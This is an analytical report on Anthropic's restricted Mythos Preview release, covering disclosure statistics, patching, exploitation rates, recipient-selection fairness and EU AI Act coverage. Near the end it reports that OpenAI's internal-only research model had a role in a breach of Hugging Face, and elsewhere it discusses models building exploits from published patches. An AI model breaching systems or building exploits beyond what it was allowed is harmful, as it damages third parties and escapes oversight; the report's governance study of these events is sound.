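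Disclosure rules also differ. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Because the method compares growth rates, these rules would bias the result only if they changed during the study period. A tightening in April 2026, for example, would have held down the Chinese numbers. Mosk looked for signs of a tightening but found that Chinese vendors themselves published more flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before, and that more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. He could not check for flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

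A harder problem is that the Chinese firms had no access to any leading American model, including the public ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so the Glasswing firms gained several new tools in the same six months. Mosk tested part of this by allowing for a separate effect from February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public. The estimate for Mythos Preview then fell from 0.784, or about 120 percent more disclosures, to 0.486, or about 63 percent more. The lower estimate may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the February effect absorbs some of that. The 120 percent figure probably includes some benefit from models that anyone outside the barred countries could buy.

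Mosk's second comparison deals with this better. It uses 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet, which could buy the same public models but were not launch partners. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40 percent relative to theirs (an estimate of 0.339), and the statistical evidence for any rise is weaker. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. Some may also have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations that got the model in April, which would make the measured effect too small.

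The shorter period probably explains much of the gap between 40 and 120 percent. Measured against the Chinese firms, the effect was also modest in the first two months of access and grew later. For a firm that could already use good public models, 40 percent is the safer figure for the first two months, and nobody has a comparable estimate for later months.

Mosk also added Russian firms to the Chinese group. The data include only nine Russian firms, with ten flaws in total that year, so the study contains almost no separate evidence about Russia.

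### What the firms found, and who found it

The doubling in disclosures seems to reflect new, significant flaws rather than trivial ones or old reports. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that would do above-average damage, rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms, or by about 23 per firm per month. Flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. The increase covered memory errors, which AI tools find easily because the program crashes, and also mistakes in access control and cryptography, which no automatic test can confirm. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests new discoveries rather than a backlog.

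The firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws per firm per month before they had access and 32 afterwards. This eightfold rise is the best evidence that Mythos Preview itself made a difference. But reports from outsiders rose more in absolute terms, from about 18 to 54 a month. Outside researchers did not have Mythos Preview, but they may have had better public models or more interest in looking. In either case, the firms would have received many of those reports without Glasswing. Flaws found internally make up only a third of the total increase, or two fifths if flaws with no named finder in the vendor's own advisories count as internal.

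VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much less favorable count. By 9 November the firm had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. The two counts are compatible because VulnCheck included only flaws credited to Anthropic, which are mostly in open-source projects. Mosk's count also includes flaws that members such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and published.

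### Repairs

To see whether the extra work slowed repairs, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when each flaw was reported and fixed. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least as fast as before, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

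These figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and published. Unrepaired flaws in a firm's private queue don't lengthen the measured repair time, however many there are. Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month of the launch, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is more than all the CVEs published worldwide in the first ten months of the year. Many may never need a CVE, but some are probably still unfixed.

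A later study, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), examined ten years of Zero Day Initiative reports and found that the median repair took between 96 and 119 days in every year, including 2026. In the most recent quarter, the median reached 148 days, the longest in the series. This may be an early sign of strain, but that quarter had only 28 fixed cases, so it is too soon to call this a trend.

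They also found that fix rates depend heavily on how a report reaches maintainers. Maintainers had fixed 25 percent of the flaws that Anthropic sent them after review by a security firm, but only 5 percent of those it sent directly. Some other programmes that sent outside maintainers a few carefully chosen reports had fix rates of 58 to 94 percent. The programmes differ in age and the kind of flaw they report, which explains some of the gap. Still, the comparison supports giving access to code owners, who can make the repairs themselves.

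A fix protects only the people who install it, and Mosk had no data on installation. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon figure that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 percent of known exploited flaws in 2025. Attackers may also be able to use a fix to build an exploit before customers receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 built working Firefox exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. So a vendor that discloses twice as many flaws also gives its customers twice as many fixes to install before attackers exploit them.

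### Outside researchers

A vendor's own team, once it has a much better model, is likely to find many flaws before bug bounty hunters and other outside researchers do. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and compared those who had worked on Glasswing firms' code with those who had worked elsewhere. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it, relative to those who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

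The 57 percent drop is small in absolute terms. Most researchers report very few flaws, so even the 981 who did most of their work on Glasswing code each reported only about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Outsiders as a whole reported more flaws to the Glasswing firms than before, because so many new people began reporting. Lbath and colleagues found the same influx across the whole CVE list, where first-time finders received 70 percent of the credits in 2026, up from 51 percent in 2025.

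Some of the decline may have other causes. The specialists' output on Glasswing code was already falling gradually during 2025. Bounty programmes also changed their terms. Google, a Glasswing firm, shifted its rewards towards the reports it found most useful, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites sources on the end of the bounty for curl, a widely used download tool, in January, and on a platform that takes deposits from people who submit reports. Such changes could push researchers elsewhere even if no vendor had Mythos.

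If the move is real, firms without access gain something, because experienced people spend more time on their code. Mosk's main estimate would then be slightly too low, since some of the extra reports went to his comparison group.

### Attacks

Publishing a flaw warns users but also shows attackers where to look, so Mosk checked whether attackers exploited the additional flaws. He used two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from VulnCheck. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited, with the share before the launch in brackets. Asterisks mark changes statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

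| Exploited | Against Chinese firms | Against large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | −0.92* (1.42) | −0.61 (1.64) |
| Within three months | −0.78 (1.73) | −1.24* (1.89) |
| Before or on the day of publication (zero-days) | −0.85* (1.20) | −0.87* (1.42) |

The share exploited within a month therefore fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, and the share of zero-days fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms and 60 percent relative to the others. The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same, at roughly 6.5 a month across the Glasswing firms, while the total number of disclosed flaws rose, so Mosk did not find that Glasswing prevented attacks. For example, if attackers exploit 6 flaws whether firms disclose 400 or 800, the share falls from 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent without anyone being safer from attack. Mosk calls the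 decline "suggestive rather than established".

The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak here. Only eight of the flaws in their products in the study period were exploited within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes much longer to appear, a median of 175 days after publication, so most of it falls outside the study's windows.

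The number did not rise, which is still reassuring. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found a similar pattern across all software. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in earlier periods, although the number of disclosures had grown sharply. This evidence is only partly independent of Mosk's, because Garrity works for VulnCheck, whose catalogue Mosk used. Lbath and colleagues, who relied on CISA's list alone, also found no clear change in how quickly attacks follow disclosure.

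Garrity also identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same as the rate for all flaws. If the extra flaws at Glasswing firms are equally attractive to attackers, more disclosures should eventually bring more attacks. Mosk could rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but his numbers are too small to exclude a moderate rise.

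He also could not tell whether Glasswing prevented attacks. Before the launch, attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and the thirteen firms see only about four a month, so an effect on attacks would take longer to show up.

### The worldwide count

The research group Epoch AI counts CVEs from all sources, without trying to separate firms with access from firms without it. Its first analysis looked at 21 major vendors and open-source projects. As Epoch AI (2026) reported in an update, these organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and about 2,500 in July, against a record of about 490 in any month before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), updated on 5 December, extends the count to everyone who issues CVEs:

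| Month | All CVEs | High and critical |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 monthly average | 3,983 | 1,634 |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

Most of the increase came after June, by which time Anthropic had expanded Glasswing and released Fable 5 to the public. But under the industry's 90-day disclosure convention, many flaws found in April would appear in July, so the timing alone can't show how much of the rise is due to early access. Growth almost stopped in November, but it is too soon to know whether the surge has peaked.

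Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in security. The Linux project began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of ordinary bug fixes, which raised CVE totals for two years. Epoch AI adds that people may be searching for flaws more than before.

Lbath and colleagues report that in the first ten months of 2026, CVEs that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold on the previous year, while those from third parties such as bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. In earlier years, third-party CVEs had grown faster. This agrees with Mosk's finding that code owners gained most, but the figures cover owners in general, including many who never had access to Mythos.

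### European and other allied firms

Mosk did not set up a European comparison group. His 26 large firms include one European company, the German software firm SAP, whose monthly disclosures rose from 15 before the launch to 17 in April and May and 21 between June and September. That rise was slower than Microsoft's or Google's. But Intel and Fortinet, which are American and were also outside the launch group, disclosed fewer flaws than before, while Oracle went from 28 a month to 719. There is no obvious pattern by nationality, and any of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June without saying so.

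The closest estimate for an excluded European software maker is the 40 percent gap with large non-Chinese firms, because those firms had the same public models as European ones. The estimate that exclusion halves the number of flaws a firm finds does not apply to European firms, because it comes from firms that could not use American models at all. The 40 percent gap is in disclosures, and Mosk found no matching difference in attacks.

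Restricting access harms users abroad less than it harms software makers without access, because users still get security fixes from the makers that have it. A German hospital that runs Windows, for example, gets Microsoft's fixes. The disadvantage falls on products whose makers lack access, wherever their customers are, and on organisations without access that write their own software.

The evidence is especially limited for banks and public agencies, because they mostly use software rather than publish it and so rarely appear on the CVE list. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, had no recorded flaws between January 2024 and September 2026. A financial supervisor therefore cannot use Mosk's results to judge whether banks with Mythos became safer than banks without it.

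Researchers could gather better evidence without anyone handing over the model. If Anthropic told European authorities which organisations had joined in June and when, researchers could compare them with similar firms that joined later or never joined. The authorities could ask both groups how many serious flaws their own teams found, how many they repaired and how soon users installed the fixes.

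## Judging how recipients are chosen

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public and chose which organisations would still get it. People who call Glasswing a governance failure and people who call it responsible are often judging different decisions. The security evidence made withholding the model reasonable at the time, but it has little bearing on the choice of recipients. A developer can be right to withhold a model and still choose the wrong recipients, or choose the right ones without explaining how it picked them.

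Two of Europe's central bankers accepted the restriction but objected to who was given access. In The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), describes the handling of Mythos as "a good example of a responsible company" but adds that no governance framework exists for such cases. By May she was also saying that the ECB's lack of access put it at a disadvantage, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Urges Banks to Quickly Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks* (2026). Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported on 21 April that Joachim Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank, also wanted to prevent misuse. He argued, however, that "all relevant institutions should have access", because otherwise the restriction would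 distort competition.

### The argument for starting with a few large firms

The defence of Glasswing rests on four premises:

- A model that builds working exploits would do serious harm if everyone could use it at once.
- No law obliged Anthropic to release the model, or to give it to anyone in particular.
- Attackers can put such a model to use faster than defenders can, so a simultaneous release helps attackers first.
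- A vendor that repairs widely used software protects everyone who runs it.

If all four are true, a developer acts reasonably by giving the model to a few large software makers first. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, reached much the same conclusion after meeting Anthropic on 14 April. In Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026), he calls working with defenders first "the responsible path" and says it gives people who protect critical systems a head start.

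AISI's and Carnegie Mellon's tests support the premise about harm. The legal premise is probably true too. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the EU's AI Act, said that Anthropic would have faced binding duties in Europe if it had released the model there, but those duties don't oblige a developer to release a model. Even so, the legal premise doesn't prove much, because a lawful choice can still be unfair.

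The premise about speed has some theoretical support. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model the release of an AI model as a race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find it and then write, test and ship a patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that a step succeeds. With Mythos Preview, they put the weekly chance at 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for building an exploit, 31 percent for writing a patch and 37 percent for testing it. Shipping always succeeds and takes a week.

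A step with a 26 percent chance per week takes 1 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.8 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps gives the average time each side needs for one flaw:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

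Giving Mythos Preview to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender slightly ahead, but users then need about nine more weeks to install the patch, so many of them remain exposed. In the full model, which also lets attackers work backwards from a published patch, a head start for defenders cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. The best head start is 24 weeks when there are two flaws and about 12 weeks when there is only one.

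These figures are much less reliable than they look. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate the weekly chances from benchmark results. The best length for a head start also depends on how much they assume the developer loses from a week's delay. The ordering in the table is more believable than the numbers, since defenders do have more steps to complete. But the model uses a single "defender" to represent everyone, so it supports giving somebody a head start without showing whether that should be Microsoft or a hospital group in Lyon.

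Only the premise about vendors is left to justify the actual list. It is a good reason to include Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, because their patches go out to users in every country, but a weak reason to include banks. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and by mid-April Morgan Stanley and BNY were also working with the model, according to The Irish Times. A bank that repairs its own payment system protects itself and its customers, but it has no patch to send to a rival in Frankfurt. A decent argument for including banks is that the failure of a large one would hurt the whole economy. The same argument applies to the biggest European banks, and executives at one of them said that week that they had not yet been able to test the model.

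### A private company as gatekeeper

The most basic objection is that a company decided whose systems would be defended first. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico that he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were making such decisions. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports his remarks and those of Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised on the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Schaake wanted agreed rules on disclosure and oversight. The essay *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* treats Glasswing as a useful precedent for strengthening defenders before a release, but warns that the arrangement lets a few private actors decide who can prepare for an attack.

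Anthropic's best reply is that nobody else was ready to choose the recipients. No government had prepared a list of critical software makers or a procedure for sharing a dangerous model with them. In April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked when such rules should be written. He said that rules that come too early may miss the target or distort the technology, and that if they come too late "things can get out of control". A company that already has the model can't wait for that debate to finish. Anthropic also suggested in its launch announcement that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

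This reply justifies Anthropic in making the April decision. It gets weaker each month, because a company that admits it is standing in for a public body should be helping to set one up. It also doesn't explain why a company acting alone would keep its criteria private.

By May the selection was no longer purely private. Schaefer reported that Washington had opposed wider access because of security concerns. This may be worse for a foreign authority than a private gatekeeper, since the US government answers to American voters. Canada's view shifted in a similar direction. In June, after a US order had taken Anthropic's newest models offline, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that it "is never a good idea to have one option", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Carney was worried about relying on American suppliers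 at all, which is a separate matter from how Anthropic picked its partners.

OpenAI also made the gatekeeper argument. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its work with governments, said AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety" while offering OpenAI's own cyber model to the European Commission. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI stood to gain customers and goodwill from Anthropic's absence.

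A commercial motive doesn't make Osborne wrong, and his argument is sound, though limited. But OpenAI's practice was closer to Anthropic's than his words suggest. In April it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited number of security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted itself. Giving more people access is generous, and Europe benefited from it, but the company that chooses the recipients is still the arbiter. To change that, OpenAI would have had to let somebody outside the company set or review the criteria.

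### An American list

The launch partners were all American, and Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos model to bolster bloc's cybersecurity* reports that the first group included no EU-based bodies. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, accepts that a head start for defenders can be valuable but questions who counts as a defender. It objects that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were already large enough to be included.

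The recipients' size is a weak objection on its own, because large vendors have the most users to protect. Their nationality is harder to defend, because SAP in Germany also makes software that companies around the world rely on, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement why no such firm was a launch partner.

One of two serious defences of the American list concerns leaks. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might have wanted only the best outside testers, with as little leak risk and bureaucracy as possible. Leak risk does grow quickly with the number of recipients. If, for illustration, each recipient had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking access during the restriction, the chance of at least one leak would be 22 percent with 50 recipients and 63 percent with 200. That is a good reason to keep the list short, but not to fill it from one country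 unless firms elsewhere are more likely to leak, which Anthropic did not argue.

The other defence blames Europe. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, calls the exclusion a rational choice, citing years of misguided regulation, a shortage of European AI expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies. The argument has some merit, since a developer that expects strict duties in a market has a reason to delay entering it. But the AI Act can't explain why Japanese and Canadian firms were also missing from the launch list. Anthropic had also signed the EU's code of practice, so it was not refusing to deal with Brussels.

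The harm to Europeans was also smaller than some of the complaints implied. European users of American software still got the patches, and Mosk found no difference in attacks between firms with access and similar firms without it. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already fixing their own flaws successfully with less sophisticated models. Frank Elderson of the ECB told banks that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction". These are good reasons for a European bank to get on with its repairs, but they don't address Nagel's point that some banks had a tool their competitors could not get.

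### Authorities that heard little

Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it had opened talks about Mythos. It had learned something about how the model works but had not been able to test it. ENISA would not comment. The Commission's AI Office had regular contact with Anthropic under the code of practice, but the Commission would not say whether the two had discussed Mythos.

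The Decoder, which reported Politico's findings, attributes much of this to European weakness. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, had tested at least 16 models, and could pay above the usual public rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire, with rigid pay and internal procedures that took months.

This is a good reason to let AISI test the model first, but not to leave the other agencies uninformed. An agency doesn't need a laboratory to be briefed on which kinds of systems are exposed, when the announcement will come and how many patches to expect. Secrecy doesn't explain the silence either, because Anthropic's leaked drafts had made the model public knowledge in late March. In the two weeks after that, Anthropic could have called each national agency and given away very little.

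Of the objections to the April selection, the one about foreign governments has the weakest reply. Anthropic's launch announcement mentions continuing discussions with US officials and offers help to "local, state, and federal representatives". It says governments across the world have essential roles to play, but doesn't mention any discussions with governments outside the US.

### Missing criteria and mixed motives

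In April Anthropic described the 40 or so additional recipients as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Thousands of organisations fit that description. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply through an existing programme, Claude for Open Source, but gave companies and public agencies no way to apply. Nobody could appeal.

A developer can defend keeping recipients' names secret. Attackers could use a published list to decide whose passwords to steal, and a company may not want to advertise that it is looking for serious flaws in its own products. But neither reason justifies keeping the selection criteria secret. Anthropic could have said publicly that it was choosing, say, makers of software that runs on more than a hundred million machines, without naming any of them.

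Without criteria for choosing recipients, outsiders can only guess at motives, and Anthropic had commercial ones. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that alarming announcements also attract investment. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income, its usage data and its customers' dependence on it. The developer keeps those benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so it may prefer more restriction than society would. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, including access to Mythos Preview for Glasswing participants.

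None of this proves that Anthropic chose for commercial reasons. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be on almost any list of critical software makers, and Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months. Commey also points out that companies can have selfish motives for open release, such as undercutting a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse. An outsider therefore can't infer much from whether a company profits from its policy. Checking whether each recipient fits a published rule is more useful.

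### Earlier ideas about selective release

Developers had argued about releasing models for years before Mythos. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019, it held back the full model out of concern about misuse and published larger versions in stages, with the largest coming 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI relied mainly on the delays between releases, which let people see what happened with the smaller versions before the larger ones came out. The choice of early recipients mattered much less than it did with Mythos.

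Structured access shifted attention from when to release a model to how to control its use. Toby Shevlane, who developed the idea, wanted developers to be able to enforce rules, watch for misuse and withdraw access. A developer with these powers can treat users differently, so it has to decide what access each user should get.

Putting defenders first comes from software security, where researchers have long told a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Choosing the recipient is easy there because only the vendor can fix the product. But a frontier model can find flaws in almost everyone's code, so almost everyone has a claim to early access.

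Commey works out when an early-access period achieves anything. The chosen defenders have to finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Write μ for the defenders' rate of finishing per year, λ for the attackers' rate of finding a substitute, and τ for the length of the period in years. If finishing and substitution each have a constant chance of happening at any moment, the probability that the defenders finish in time is

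μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey assumes, for illustration, that attackers need a little over a year on average (λ = 0.95). Over a six-month period, defenders who need three months on average (μ = 4) then have a 74 percent chance of finishing before the attackers and before the period ends, compared with 32 percent for defenders who need a year (μ = 1). On these numbers, a developer should prefer organisations that can patch quickly, which again favours big vendors.

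Speed isn't the only consideration, because the slow organisations are often the ones in most danger and have few other ways to get such a tool. A criminal group or a foreign state may steal a model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign substitute, but a small hospital can do none of that. Commey shows that a restriction puts attackers ahead of the excluded defenders whenever attackers find substitutes faster than those defenders do. A fair selection process therefore has to include something for organisations that can't get on the list, such as help installing patches.

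Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with stricter checks on users at each higher tier. They focus on who should set the boundaries between tiers. Developers could assign the tiers themselves, which is quick, but nobody would verify the result. Legislators could set thresholds, which have more authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that publishes the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access. They suggest that national AI safety institutes fill this role domestically and a standards body fill it internationally.

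Their proposal would have been little help on 7 April, since no such body existed. It also offers less guidance on choosing between two deserving applicants than on classifying models. But a developer can publish the criteria on its own website without waiting for a new institution.

### Five tests of a selection

These proposals and complaints suggest five tests that an authority can apply to any restricted release.

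**Stated reasons.** The developer should explain why it is withholding the model and, separately, why these recipients should have it. Commey recommends a release memorandum that lists the groups affected and estimates each group's chances of getting a comparable model with and without a release. The memorandum should also cover the excluded groups.

The developer should publish its criteria in enough detail for an outsider to predict roughly whether an organisation qualifies. An organisation that thinks it qualifies should be able to apply, and to ask for a review if the developer refuses.

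Before announcing a model publicly, the developer should notify the agencies responsible for networks it could attack. This doesn't require giving them access to the model or getting their consent.

Someone who doesn't profit from the list of recipients should check it. Bengio asked for ways governments or third parties could review the technology, and the choice of recipients needs the same kind of review. A review of the model's abilities, such as AISI's, does not cover that choice.

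The developer should name a date for reconsidering the restriction and the events that would bring that date forward. Commey's list includes new foreign open-weight models, a large fall in running costs, the removal of safeguards and a failure to deliver promised repairs. Early access should also have milestones, such as testing patches and covering open-source components.

A developer in a hurry can meet some of the tests within a few days by stating its reasons, publishing a rule, briefing the agencies and naming a date. Finding a credible reviewer takes longer, so a missing review is forgivable at launch but much less so after several months.

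### Glasswing in April and June 2026

| Test | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Clear for withholding, partial for the recipients | Clearer for both |
| Published criteria | A broad description | One common criterion, no public threshold |
| Notice to authorities | US officials involved, most European agencies told little | Commission told a few days ahead |
| Outside review | Of the model's abilities only | Consultation, no independent review |
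| Date for reconsideration | A public report promised within 90 days | A forecast of 6 to 12 months, no date |

Anthropic explained well in April why it was withholding the model. It said what the model could do, gave examples and admitted that similar models would soon spread. It gave weaker reasons for its choice of recipients. It said that partners' systems make up a large part of what attackers can reach, which explains why it included the software makers but not why it included JPMorganChase. The promised 90-day report on lessons and repaired flaws would have been due on 6 July, but Anthropic did not promise to review who was in the programme.

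Some of these faults are excusable, because Anthropic had a model that could attack widely used software, and spending a few weeks perfecting a selection procedure would have delayed patches by as long. But providing notice and criteria would have taken almost no effort. The April selection was a failure of governance on those two points, even though withholding the model was reasonable and most of the named recipients were sensible choices. Governments share the blame for the lack of an outside reviewer, because they had not set one up.

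The June expansion was better. Anthropic now gave a common criterion, that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, and said it would next favour operators of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. A company could now use these details to guess whether it might be chosen. Anthropic also planned to extend the programme's geographical reach much further.

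Outsiders still could not find out for certain how Anthropic chose recipients. Anthropic didn't publish the security requirements that new members had to meet or set a threshold for "catastrophic". According to Dastin (2026), it declined to name the new organisations, although a spokesperson confirmed that they included government bodies. The announcement didn't describe how to apply for the expansion or how to appeal.

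The Commission received slightly more notice than before. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that ENISA would join. That was two or three days before the public announcement, enough time to prepare a statement but not to influence the choice. CEPS says that ENISA had petitioned for its place for weeks. The US government, by contrast, had worked with Anthropic on the expansion for several weeks.

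The weakest part of the June decision was the timetable. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew nobody else had either. It told reporters it hoped to bring models of this class to all customers in the coming weeks. Fable 5 went on general sale seven days later. An agency in Madrid or Ottawa that had read the announcement could not have told whether to plan for a week of restriction or a year.

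Anthropic had set no milestones either. In late May, most of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch. Under Commey's test, a shortfall in promised repairs should reopen the decision, but without a promised number, nobody could say whether repairs had fallen short. A developer planning a restricted release could set a target at the start, such as patches for half of the reported flaws within four months, and commit to paying for more maintainers or widening access if it misses.

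## Working out what EU law requires of a withheld model

The AI Act doesn't require a developer to supply a model to anyone, so a European bank can't use it to get access to a withheld model. The Act sets out what a developer must document, test, report and fix once it has put a model on the EU market, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents about a withheld model and test it if the developer has supplied it to someone in the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies when no one in the EU has the model, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

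The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it, so earlier versions of the text are out of date. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act. They did not change the August start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

### Whether the Act reaches the model

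The duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than that.

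Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Under Article 3 of the Act, a company makes a model available when it supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Free credits like those Anthropic gave Glasswing members therefore make no difference. The definition doesn't require a general release. The Commission counts access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application. On the ordinary reading, then, a developer that gives a login to one approved company in Munich has placed the model on the market.

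Whether the Act applies is less clear when an American customer has staff in Europe. Microsoft and Google, two of the launch partners, both employ engineers in the EU. If those engineers used Mythos Preview there, Anthropic arguably supplied it for use in the EU, even without a European customer. The law firm Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. An authority that wants to know whether the Act applies should therefore ask the developer whether its contracts allow use in the EU and when anyone there first logged in.

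European customers who install a patch that Microsoft wrote with the model's help receive a repaired product but never use the model itself. Article 2 extends the Act to some AI systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it. But that rule covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the duties discussed here apply to models, so it is a weak basis for saying that Anthropic owed the Commission anything in April.

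### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use a model internally, often for weeks or months, before a restricted release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls this internal deployment. Whether the Act covers it became an urgent question after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". She argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and that companies can't assume it doesn't. She adds that developers increasingly use AI to build more AI, often entirely in-house.

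Much of the dispute is about Recital 97. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage, which makes four points in this order:

1. If a developer builds its model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model counts as on the market.
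2. The duties don't apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.
3. Models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".
4. The definition leaves out models that a developer uses before market placement for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping.

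Supporters of a broad reading take the word "always" to mean that the exception for internal use never applies to a model powerful enough to pose systemic risk. An early European Commission document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), partly supports this reading. It gives the exception a third condition, that the model is not one with systemic risk.

That document still starts from a model inside an AI system that the developer has sold or put into service. Under Article 3, a developer puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is in the Union. A developer whose staff use the model only in California hasn't done that, but one whose engineers use it every day in an EU office may well have.

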